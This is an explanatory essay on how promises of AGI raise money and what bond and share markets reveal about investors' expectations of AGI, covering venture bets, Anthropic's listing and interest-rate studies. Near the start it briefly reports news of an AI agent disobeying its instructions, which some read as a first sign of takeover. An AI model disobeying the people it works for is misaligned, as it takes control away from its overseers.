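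Increased use of AI is a weaker explanation for the sudden worry in September. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), the share of people who reported using AI almost every day was 22% in February and March and 16% in June and July, so new users can't easily account for the worry. The public was also gloomy about AI well before the autumn. Early in the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% expected a negative one.

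News events best fit the timing of the public's alarm, but books may also have contributed. A report that an AI agent has disobeyed its instructions can be read as a sign of faulty software or as the first sign of a takeover, and writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky spent years developing the second interpretation. Journalists and worried employees may have picked it up from them long before September. With *The AGI Chronicles*, the news clearly came first. Pollsters had recorded the alarm before the book went on sale in October, and Here & Now introduced its interview with Roose by saying that the world had begun to wake up to these warnings in the previous month or so. The book probably benefited from the news more than it added to public fear.

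## How do promises of AGI raise money for AI companies?

AI companies can raise money for AGI without the public believing in it, because a few hundred investors can supply the money, and even they don't have to think AGI is likely. Many early investors run venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies before they make a profit. Most of these stakes do badly, and a fund earns its return from the one or two companies that grow enormously. These funds are therefore designed to make bets such as buying a stake in a company that has a small chance of building AGI.

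### A small chance of a huge return

Suppose a fund puts $10 million into a company that has a 2% chance of returning 200 times the money and a 98% chance of returning nothing. The expected value of the stake is

0.02 × 200 × $10 million = $40 million

which is four times what the fund paid. The likeliest outcome by far is a total loss, so an investor who looked only at that would refuse. A fund can accept because it makes many such bets. With 50 of them, the chance that at least one pays off is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and a single success returns four times everything the fund invested.

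That calculation assumes the 50 companies succeed or fail independently. If they all depend on AGI arriving soon, they will tend to fail together, and holding 50 of them gives much less protection.

The expected return also depends heavily on the 2% estimate. If the money is tied up for ten years, an expected fourfold return is about 15% a year, which is reasonable compensation for the risk. At a 1% chance, the expected return is only twofold, or about 7% a year, which an ordinary share index might match. Nobody can measure the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance of something that has never happened, but a founder who persuades an investor that the chance is 2% rather than 1% doubles the stake's apparent value.

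This reasoning works less well as companies grow. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in 2025, and a 200-fold return on that would be $60 trillion, about half of what the world economy produces in a year. Later investors need better odds of a smaller gain, or a belief that somebody else will soon pay more for their shares. Some have made large gains by selling or holding as prices rose. Anthropic was worth $183 billion in December 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Eleven months later, it listed on the stock market at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). Anyone who held shares throughout made several times their money on paper without waiting for AGI.

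### From a promise to a contract

An investor who turns down an ordinary start-up only misses a possible profit, but if the promise of AGI is true, one who turns down the winner may also own shares in the businesses it ruins. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, observes that talk of AGI makes it sound inevitable, because if one company doesn't build it, another will. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow to reach superintelligence was the greater risk. Several companies can follow this reasoning at the same time, even though only one can be first.

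AI companies spend most of the money they raise on computing power, because models have improved as developers trained them with more of it. The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of AGI has a "market-boosting function", since a goal that is always just ahead justifies buying more chips and building more data centres. It adds that this favours the few companies that already control these resources.

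Data centres take years to build, so an AI company has to order computing long before it knows what it will sell. Waiting is also expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's securities filing that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on short-term computing deals, which cost much more than its multi-year contracts. Anthropic has since committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

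Some suppliers of AI companies are also their shareholders. Google has invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud service. Google can count that contract as future sales and build more data centres to meet it. The arrangement makes sense for both, since Anthropic needs computers and Google has them, but it makes demand look more independent than it is. If Anthropic grew too slowly to pay, Google would lose money on both its shares and the contract.

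Harro van Lente describes a promise-requirement cycle in which a hope that sponsors accept becomes a target with a schedule. For Anthropic, the requirements are legal obligations. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it when it filed to go public. Even with about $81 billion more from the share sale, that would cover less than a quarter of the obligations. Customers or new investors will have to provide the rest, which gives the company a strong reason to keep both optimistic.

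### What the companies told investors

OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to making AGI benefit everyone, and the company set up a profit-making arm the following year. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, a limit that would matter only if returns could go higher. Sam Altman said in 2019 that OpenAI had no idea how it would earn revenue, but that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way. In its terms of investment, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody knew what role money would play after AGI.

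Investors still backed OpenAI. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with the company in January 2023. In April 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion. Belsunces Gonçalves describes the round as the largest ever for a private technology start-up and says it was explicitly intended to pay for AGI research. OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion.

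The AI Now Institute cites a survey, published a month before the SoftBank round, in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. SoftBank could have agreed with them and still invested, because a bet of this kind needs only a modest chance of success.

In January 2025, SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres for OpenAI. "AGI is coming very, very soon," he said, and artificial superintelligence would follow and solve problems that people had never imagined solving. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) opens with his speech as an example of a promise that moves money and policy without referring to any definite technology. The speech fits this description, since Son gave neither a year nor a definition.

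Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI in 2024. By March 2025 investors valued it at $30 billion. It had no product and planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, so investors were paying for the goal and for Sutskever's reputation.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing is more restrained, as a document with legal consequences has to be. CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the spread of AI through the economy is "one of the largest opportunities in history" to improve life and work. That claim is about selling AI widely and would make sense without AGI. But Mowshowitz, after reading the filing closely, concludes that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI systems build their own successors. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it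 does this.

In the filing, Anthropic also made claims about models that don't exist yet. Its safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI itself has sped up. One way the company can meet it is by observing or expecting two years' worth of progress at the normal pace in a single year, with automated research plausibly responsible for much of the gain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic said that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. On 2 November, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, eight days before setting the share price, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen from current models.

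Outside evidence gave this some support. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's own help was much of the reason. The expectations about future models are harder to assess, and anyone who bought the shares had to take them on trust. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify the models, the size of the speed-up or the date. Anthropic also kept METR from publishing its forecasts for future models, on the grounds that such details could help competitors.

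The statement appears among the risk factors, the part of a prospectus that lists what could go wrong. In the same pages, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Shareholders can also read a warning that AI is speeding up its own development as a sign that the product is about to get much better. Demand for the shares was strong. Krudy reports that Anthropic priced them at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and sold 980 million instead of the planned 825 million. The $81 billion it raised was the most for any company before underwriters took up any extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). SpaceX's sale in June eventually reached $85.7 billion with such shares included. But Anthropic's filing also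 showed very fast revenue growth, so we can't tell from the price how much buyers were paying for future models.

Leopold Aschenbrenner raised money on a forecast without building any AI. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, he started an investment fund of the same name, with the founders of the payments company Stripe among its backers. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year, when the S&P 500 returned about 6%. The fund bought shares in companies that would gain from an AI boom, such as chipmakers and electricity suppliers.

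Because Aschenbrenner invests on his own thesis, he stands to lose money if he is wrong, and he also has a reason to want others to agree with him. The fund's gains are weak evidence for AGI by 2027, because an electricity supplier's shares rise when AI companies order data centres, whether or not AGI ever arrives. The gains have mainly depended on whether spending on AI would grow faster than other investors expected, and in early 2025 he was right that it would.

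### Testing the idea of deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves's paper on deep hype explains why promises of AGI can keep attracting money for so long. It sorts the uncertainties about AGI into nine kinds. Four concern what the technology is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, rivalry between states, human survival and ethics. Each gives promoters some latitude in what they promise. If nobody has settled what AGI is for, a drug company and an army can both hope to benefit from it. If the date is vague, promoters can say AGI is close enough to need money now without having to deliver it yet.

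Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "sociotechnical fictions" for imagined technologies that people discuss with the authority of science, as if they were already on the way. When venture capitalists fund such a vision, their money makes it look serious, which attracts more investors. Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that changes in predicted AGI dates often reflect funding cycles. The paper lists several forecasts but doesn't compare them with the dates of funding rounds, so this remains a guess. The predictions would also change if forecasters were responding to new results.

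The central claim, that AGI promises are nearly impossible to check, can be tested against specific promises. Three of the promises in the table come from Anthropic or its founders. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* gives the date for "closing the loop" on a timeline as "20XX?". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was much more definite in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

| Promise or forecast | Date | Measure |
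|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018): AGI that benefits all of humanity | None | A definition of AGI, but none of "benefits" |
| Son (January 2025): AGI "very, very soon" | None | None |
| Altman (September 2024): superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | Loose: 2,000 days end in 2030 and 5,000 in 2038 | None |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic (October 2024): powerful AI as early as 2026, or much later | No latest date | A detailed description |
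| Microsoft and OpenAI (reported in 2024): AGI is a system that can generate $100 billion in profit | None | Clear, but it measures profit |
| Anthropic: agents that build their own successors | "20XX?" | Fairly clear |
| Shane Legg (2011): 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | 2028 | Roughly human-level ability |
| Clark (May 2026): more than 60% chance that an AI fully trains its successor | End of 2028 | Fairly clear |

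Deep hype describes Son's promise well and Altman's fairly well. Clark's is different because it can be checked. In January 2029, people with access to the leading companies will be able to say whether a model has trained its successor without human help, although they may argue about the word "fully". If none has, that would count against Clark's 60% forecast but wouldn't refute it. Amodei carefully defined powerful AI, but the date he gave for it can't turn out wrong.

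The $100 billion measure in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is clear, but a company could make that much from advertising with a system that nobody would call intelligent. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts must confirm any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. This leaves the definition of AGI open, but OpenAI can no longer decide alone whether it has reached it.

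Belsunces Gonçalves also gives too little weight to tests of the promise along the way. The paper treats ChatGPT's success as blurring the line between fiction and fact and so helping the hype. But OpenAI's researchers had argued in 2020 that larger models would perform better, and they could have been wrong. When larger models did perform better, investors had evidence for part of the promise. The idea of deep hype applies best to the rest of the promise, that systems able to do a great deal of useful work will lead to a transformed civilisation.

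### Present sales or future AGI?

AGI may still lack a business model, as Belsunces Gonçalves wrote in 2025, but the systems that companies build on the way to it now have one. Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), and was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Computing cost the company 160% of its revenue in 2025 but 48% in the first half of 2026. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it paid for expensive short-term computing and recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

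Anthropic's spending on training new models is both a bet on AGI and a cost of keeping its current customers. More than 80% of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to Azhar (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*. If the company stopped training, it would probably lose many of its customers to rivals within a year.

Another way to judge the share price is to work out the future sales needed to justify it. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify the $965 billion valuation that investors gave it in May. It would also have to keep 40% to 50% of that revenue after the direct costs of providing its service. Third-quarter revenue was running at about $68 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by 50% to 60% a year until 2030. Scaling PitchBook's figures up to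 the $1.5 trillion listing gives required revenue of $540 billion to $700 billion, and growth of roughly 70% to 80% a year.

These rates are high for a company of this size, though Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter to the third. Reaching them wouldn't require AGI. Revenue of $600 billion is roughly 5% of what American employers pay in wages and salaries, and Anthropic sells worldwide. A very good AI assistant for programmers, lawyers and accountants might earn that much while people still did most jobs. AGI wouldn't guarantee the revenue either, because several companies might build it around the same time and compete on price. Will Hobbs, the chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes", partly because nobody knows how well AI companies can protect themselves from competitors.

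The spending looks more speculative for the industry as a whole. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, twice as much as a year before, according to the news agency Xinhua. About 93% came from data centres, and net income was $65.3 billion. These profits come from actual sales, but Nvidia's customers buy chips for work they expect to sell over the next several years. If that work doesn't sell, they will order fewer chips and Nvidia's revenue will fall.

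Nvidia's data-centre sales for the quarter were more than six times Anthropic's revenue in roughly the same months. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because companies earn money from a chip for several years, and Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose which adverts people see. Those two companies can pay for a lot of equipment from existing profits. In February 2026 Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors to expect combined capital spending of about $490 billion to $520 billion that year. They don't publish how much of it depends on AGI. The sales figures suggest that today's products justify a good part of the spending, and that most of the rest is a bet on much more capable AI, which may or may not count as AGI.

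### Why a bubble can form around something real

Financial institutions have warned that AI may be in a bubble, a rise in prices far beyond what later earnings can support. In October 2025 the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, compared the boom with the internet bubble of the late 1990s. He thought a crash was possible but unlikely to endanger the financial system, because companies were paying for most of the investment from their own cash. Two months later the Bank of England reported industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. It expected about half of the money to come from outside the companies, mostly as debt. Losses from a fall in share prices land on shareholders, but banks and other lenders lose money when borrowers fail, so more debt weakens Gourinchas's reassurance.

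Neither institution was arguing that AI doesn't work. A company's share price depends on how much profit investors expect it to make, how soon, and how much of it they expect competitors to take. Investors can be wrong about all three even if the technology succeeds. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for a data centre that earns $1.5 billion a year after running costs, and the chips are obsolete after five years. By then, customers have paid $7.5 billion more than the running costs, but the company is still $2.5 billion short of repaying the loan, before interest.

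Investors in Britain's railways in the 1840s were right that trains would replace coaches and canals, but railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Parliament had approved thousands of miles of new line in 1846 alone. Many of the lines competed for the same passengers, and building them cost more than promoters had said. The network still roughly tripled over the same years, and people used it for generations.

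Internet investors made a similar mistake about timing in the late 1990s. Telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone then needed, and several went bankrupt. Traffic later grew enough to use much of it, which benefited companies that had not paid to lay it. Similarly, an AI company that signs contracts expecting AGI by 2028 could run out of money in 2030, even if AGI arrives in 2033.

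An AI crash would probably leave less behind than the railway and optical fibre crashes did, because track and fibre last for decades and AI chips go out of date in a few years. If a failed company's data centres were sold, the buildings and power connections would stay useful to the buyer for much longer than the chips.

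## Do financial markets act as if AGI were near?

AI shares can pay off without AGI, so their high price is poor evidence that investors expect it. Economists have therefore looked at government bonds. A government bond pays the same sum whichever AI company succeeds, so its price depends mainly on how much people want money later rather than now. They should want later money less if they expect AGI to make them far richer or to kill them.

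### Why interest rates carry information about AGI

What matters here is the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. Some government bonds make payments that rise with consumer prices, so their returns show the real rate directly. In a standard economic model, the rate depends on four things:

r = ρ + m + γg − ½γ²σ²

In this formula, r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (how much people prefer to have things sooner), and m is the yearly chance of extinction. The variable g is expected growth in consumption, or spending on goods and services, and σ is the uncertainty about that growth. The parameter γ is risk aversion, which also measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer.

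People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today and some reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. With γ = 2, three extra percentage points of growth raise the interest rate by six points, other things equal. Fear of extinction also raises the rate, since savings are useless if nobody is alive to spend them. A 3% yearly chance of extinction adds three points.

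Uncertainty lowers the interest rate because people save more in case things go badly. The effect is usually tiny. If growth typically varies by two percentage points from year to year, uncertainty lowers the rate by less than a tenth of a point. But if AI made growth vary by 17 points, uncertainty would lower the rate by almost six points, about enough to cancel the effect of three extra points of growth.

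Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today. Extinction would make shares worthless. An investor certain that AGI would arrive soon might therefore want to buy or sell shares, but under the simple model would expect interest rates to rise either way.

### What low interest rates can rule out

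In January 2023, the economics researchers Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI timelines in a forum post. They considered AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year, roughly ten times its usual rate. With γ = 1 and impatience of 1% a year, raising growth from 2% to 30% lifts the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%.

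They concluded that either such AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly wrong. They preferred the first explanation because they thought markets usually combine information well, and they argued that investors were decisively rejecting the idea of AGI within ten years. Anyone sure that investors were wrong could profit by borrowing cheaply or betting that rates would rise.

The argument depends on growth affecting interest rates in reality as well as in the model. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of the argument, examines inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. In surveys of professional forecasters from a larger group of countries, higher expected growth also went with higher rates. None of these economies has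 ever grown at close to 30% a year, so applying the pattern to AGI means extending it far beyond the data.

The evidence on extinction is more indirect. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where people began to save more and spend more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But a person with a fatal illness may still save for their children, which would make no sense if everyone were going to die.

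The jump from 3% to 31% also assumes that investors are certain about faster growth. A modest chance of it would raise interest rates much less. In a world of explosive growth, bondholders would already be rich, so the bond's payout would be worth little to them. A 10% chance of that world can therefore lower the bond's price today by at most about 10%. Spread over 30 years, that raises the interest rate by only about a third of a percentage point.

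The table applies the same model to different levels of confidence. It keeps γ at 1 and impatience at 1%, with growth of 2% until the jump and no chance of extinction.

| Chance that growth jumps to 30% | 10-year real rate if the jump comes after 5 years | 30-year real rate if the jump comes after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 5.1% |
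| 90% | 14.3% | 9.2% |

Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is likely within a few years, but weak evidence against a one-in-ten chance of it in the 2040s, because inflation and government borrowing can easily move rates by a third of a percentage point. A venture capitalist can bet on a small chance of AGI without disagreeing with bond investors.

Real rates have risen since 2022, but not to the levels expected if investors were confident of explosive growth. On a Mercatus Center podcast recorded in March, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the normal historical range. He thought that even 5% growth, which would be astounding for the United States, would be hard to detect from interest rates. By October the 10-year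 real rate was about 2.9%, below its peak of 4% during the internet boom, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026).

Analysts disagree about how much of the recent rise in long-term interest rates comes from AI. The News International reports that strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of it to AI, with 70% of that fifth coming from expectations of higher productivity and 25% from borrowing by AI companies. On their figures, expected productivity gains explain about 14% of the rise, less than inflation and government deficits. The economist Robin Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, also blames deficits. He points out that long-term rates barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November, although they should have fallen if the AI boom had been holding them up.

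By contrast, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) describes a day three weeks earlier, in mid-October, when the 10-year bond yield, not adjusted for inflation, fell by 0.09 percentage points to 5.10% despite two reports of higher-than-expected inflation. Bond moves over single days or weeks can't settle the argument, because too many other things affect bonds.

### Could investors expect AGI while rates stay low?

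Savers may not be thinking about AGI. Chow and colleagues reply that this wouldn't keep interest rates low if professional investors were thinking about AGI, because they could make money by selling bonds until rates rose. But the bet could take decades to pay off, and a fund manager who loses money for five years may have no clients left when it does.

Another objection, made in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that different kinds of growth would affect interest rates differently. If AGI only gave people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar would soon mean little to them. But if it led to a treatment that added 30 healthy years to a person's life, many people would start saving for it now, and rates could stay low. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could have this effect. They say the same of concern for status, since a person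 who only wants to be richer than the neighbours gains nothing when everyone gets richer together. In both cases, fear of extinction would still raise rates.

The most serious objection is that the gains may be unequal. Someone who expects AI to take their job has good reason to save more, even if the economy is growing quickly. Chow and colleagues answer that interest rates mostly reflect the plans of wealthy people, who would still want to spend some of their future wealth now. They also doubt that the economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting.

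The economist Caleb Maresca has since built a model in which unequal gains do keep rates down. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his result that growth could rise from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans fell to nearly zero. In the same model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. Low rates are therefore compatible with AGI under some assumptions. Much depends on who buys government bonds and whether those people also own the companies that would profit from AGI.

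### What bonds did when new models came out

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how rates change when there is news about AI. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors care about AI's long-term effects, a release that surprises them should move long-term bond prices.

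Yields on American government bonds fell around these dates. A bond's yield is the yearly return for someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it until the government repays it, so yields fall when prices rise. For bonds of some lengths, the average fall was more than ten basis points (a tenth of a percentage point). Yields were still lower six weeks after the release. Inflation-linked bonds showed the same pattern, so inflation alone doesn't explain the fall.

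A tenth of a point is a meaningful move in a market as large as the one for American government debt, but prices there respond to all kinds of economic news. To test whether the falls could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates, keeping the number of releases in each year the same. They looked at windows of 15 and 30 trading days on each side of a release, and corrected for having tested many bonds at once. Chance alone would produce a result as extreme as theirs about 4% of the time in the shorter window and 13% in the longer one.

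They then divided the releases by whether each was good or bad news about the speed of progress, using a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about when a general AI system will arrive. The typical forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17. For those releases, chance would produce such a result less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one. Around the other 13, yields changed too little to distinguish from chance.

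Dropping any one release made little difference, so the result does not depend mainly on GPT-4, which OpenAI released four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when investors had another reason to buy safe bonds. The direction also remained the same without any two or three releases, although some of those results were no longer statistically significant. Andrews and Farboodi also compared the releases with Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences and the publication of economic statistics. Yields on long-term bonds fell unusually far around the 17 releases, even compared with those dates.

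There are still reasons for caution. More than half of the releases came in 2025, often only days apart, so their effects are hard to separate. A test that made no assumption about when companies release models found a 12% probability of getting such a result by chance for the longer window, even for the 17 good-news releases. Yields also typically began to fall two or three weeks before a release. Some outsiders see models early, but METR, for example, received GPT-4.5 only seven days before its release. If nobody outside the companies knew much before then, something else must have caused part of the fall.

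Share prices are little evidence that investors were reacting to AI. Neither the S&P 500 index of large American companies nor Nvidia's shares moved much more than usual around the releases. It is unclear in theory which way they should move, but it is odd that AI news should affect government bonds more reliably than shares in the main maker of AI chips.

### Why yields fell when they should have risen

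Faster progress towards AGI should raise expected growth, the risk of extinction or both, and in the simple model either one raises interest rates. But Andrews and Farboodi found that interest rates fell around AI model releases. Taken literally, the model implies that each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, expected growth would fall by about 1.5 percentage points, which is most of the growth a rich country normally expects.

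Investors are unlikely to have concluded from better and better models that the economy would almost stop growing. Less fear of extinction could explain at most part of the fall in yields. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so less fear of it should raise both prices in the same proportion, but long-term ordinary bonds gained more. Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower yields, but Andrews and Farboodi estimate that it played very little part.

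Maresca's model of unequal gains gives one possible explanation for how yields could fall even though the economy as a whole is expected to grow faster. If people who hold safe bonds own few shares in AI companies and expect AI to cut their wages, news of AI progress lowers the income they expect. They then save more, which pushes yields down.

The economist Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI could lower government bond yields even if nobody expects a poorer future. Rich people save a larger share of their money than poor people do. If AI makes shareholders richer, they will save more and put some of it into safe assets such as government bonds, which pushes yields down.

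A third explanation is that AI makes the government more likely to repay its debts. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig use official budget estimates to show how much public finances depend on growth. If productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for ten years, the American government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion on benefits and other mandatory spending. Faster growth would have the reverse effect, which would benefit bondholders. They admit that Congress might give the extra money away, as it did when it cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 after the budget surpluses of the late 1990s.

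Andrews and Farboodi tested this explanation using the price of insurance against a US government default. If AI made the government's debt safer, the price should have fallen around the releases, but it showed no clear pattern. The test isn't conclusive, because a government that borrows in its own currency can let inflation reduce the value of its debt without missing a payment, and the insurance wouldn't cover that loss.

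None of these explanations easily accounts for why yields fell on good news about AI but didn't rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect the bad news wasn't really bad. Metaculus also asked forecasters whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040. Their estimated probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good-news releases, and by half a point around the other 13. People may have taken even the disappointing models as evidence that AI would go further in the end. But forecasters were already more than 95% sure by late 2023, so nearly all of this evidence comes from the first few releases.

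### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's study were closed: the company keeps the model on its own computers and sells access to it. Other companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compared 24 closed models with 23 open ones, including those of Meta, Alibaba and the French company Mistral.

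Yields fell by about ten basis points around releases of closed models and rose by about the same amount around releases of open ones. Across all 47 models, the effect was roughly zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, the split that mattered most to Andrews and Farboodi.

This makes it less likely that bond investors were reacting to progress towards AGI as such, because open and closed models use similar technology. Investors may have been reacting to who would profit. A closed model brings money to one company and its shareholders, while an open model lets thousands of businesses build their own systems, and they may need to borrow to do so, which would raise interest rates. Open models also tend to be less capable than closed ones, but Björkegren found that neither a model's performance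 nor its distance from the best model of the day explained the difference.

Share prices have also responded to investors' views of which companies will profit from AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model near the frontier that it said had cost unusually little to train and run. Shares in chipmakers and data-centre companies fell sharply as investors wondered whether AI would need so much hardware. Kimi K3, another Chinese open model near the frontier, came out in July 2026 at prices close to those of the leading models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, finds that this time the losses fell more heavily on rival Chinese AI laboratories.

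The pattern could still be a coincidence, since there were fewer than 50 releases over about three years. Andrews and Farboodi have since added Meta and DeepSeek to their own list of companies and report similar results. Both studies found that yields fell around closed releases, but they differ on whether that had anything to do with how soon people expected AGI.

### The essays of February 2026

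In February 2026 a piece of writing about AI appeared to move share prices within a day. At the start of the month Matt Shumer, an AI executive, posted an essay on X that compared the moment to February 2020, when few Americans realised that a pandemic was coming. He told office workers that they should be afraid for their jobs. *The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the essay drew 85 million views.

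On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, which publishes a popular financial newsletter, released "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo dated June 2028 and written with Alap Shah. In the story, companies replace programmers, financial advisers and managers with AI agents, and spend the savings on more AI. The people who lose their jobs spend less, so other companies cut costs by replacing more workers. Former high earners default on their mortgages, and software companies can't repay their loans because their customers now build their own programs. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls by 38%.

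The memo described a scenario that readers could find alarming without thinking it likely. On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by more than 800 points, or 1.66%. Software companies did especially badly.

Some analysts blamed the fall more on the state of the market than on the memo's argument. Claudio Irigoyen of Bank of America pointed to "crowded positioning", meaning that many investors had made the same bets and tried to get out of them together. He compared the fall to a bank run started by a false rumour. Analysts at UBS and Apollo had similarly warned that amateur traders now make up so much of the market that a good story can move prices. On these accounts, another frightening story might have set off the fall just as the memo did.

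The fullest reply to the memo came from Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes it. The firm said that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before and that the number of people using AI every day at work was steady. It argued that new technologies usually spread slowly at first, and that replacing office workers on such a scale would take far more computing power than existed. Rising demand would also raise the price of computing until people were cheaper than machines for some jobs.

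Job advertisements from early 2026 can show that a collapse hadn't begun, but they are weak evidence about 2028. Citadel's point about the price of computing is stronger, although it depends on demand growing faster than chips and algorithms improve. Citadel's best argument is that when a company replaces a worker with AI, the worker's wages become somebody else's income. Total spending would collapse only if the people who receive that income neither spent nor invested it. In Citrini's own story, companies spend the savings on more AI, and that money goes to chipmakers, builders and electricity suppliers.

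Halperin made the same objection on the Mercatus Center's podcast, adding that "doing macroeconomics in words is hard". But many people can get poorer even if total spending doesn't fall. In Britain during the early industrial revolution, output per person grew for decades while wages stagnated, a period economists call the Engels' pause. Critics of the memo can therefore reject the financial crash it describes and still expect hard times for office workers.

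Bloch (2026) responded with a rival memo, *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM*, also set in June 2028. It starts from similar technology but describes the opposite outcome, in which unemployment is 3.1%, the S&P 500 has passed 12,000 and the typical household can buy 18% more than in 2025.

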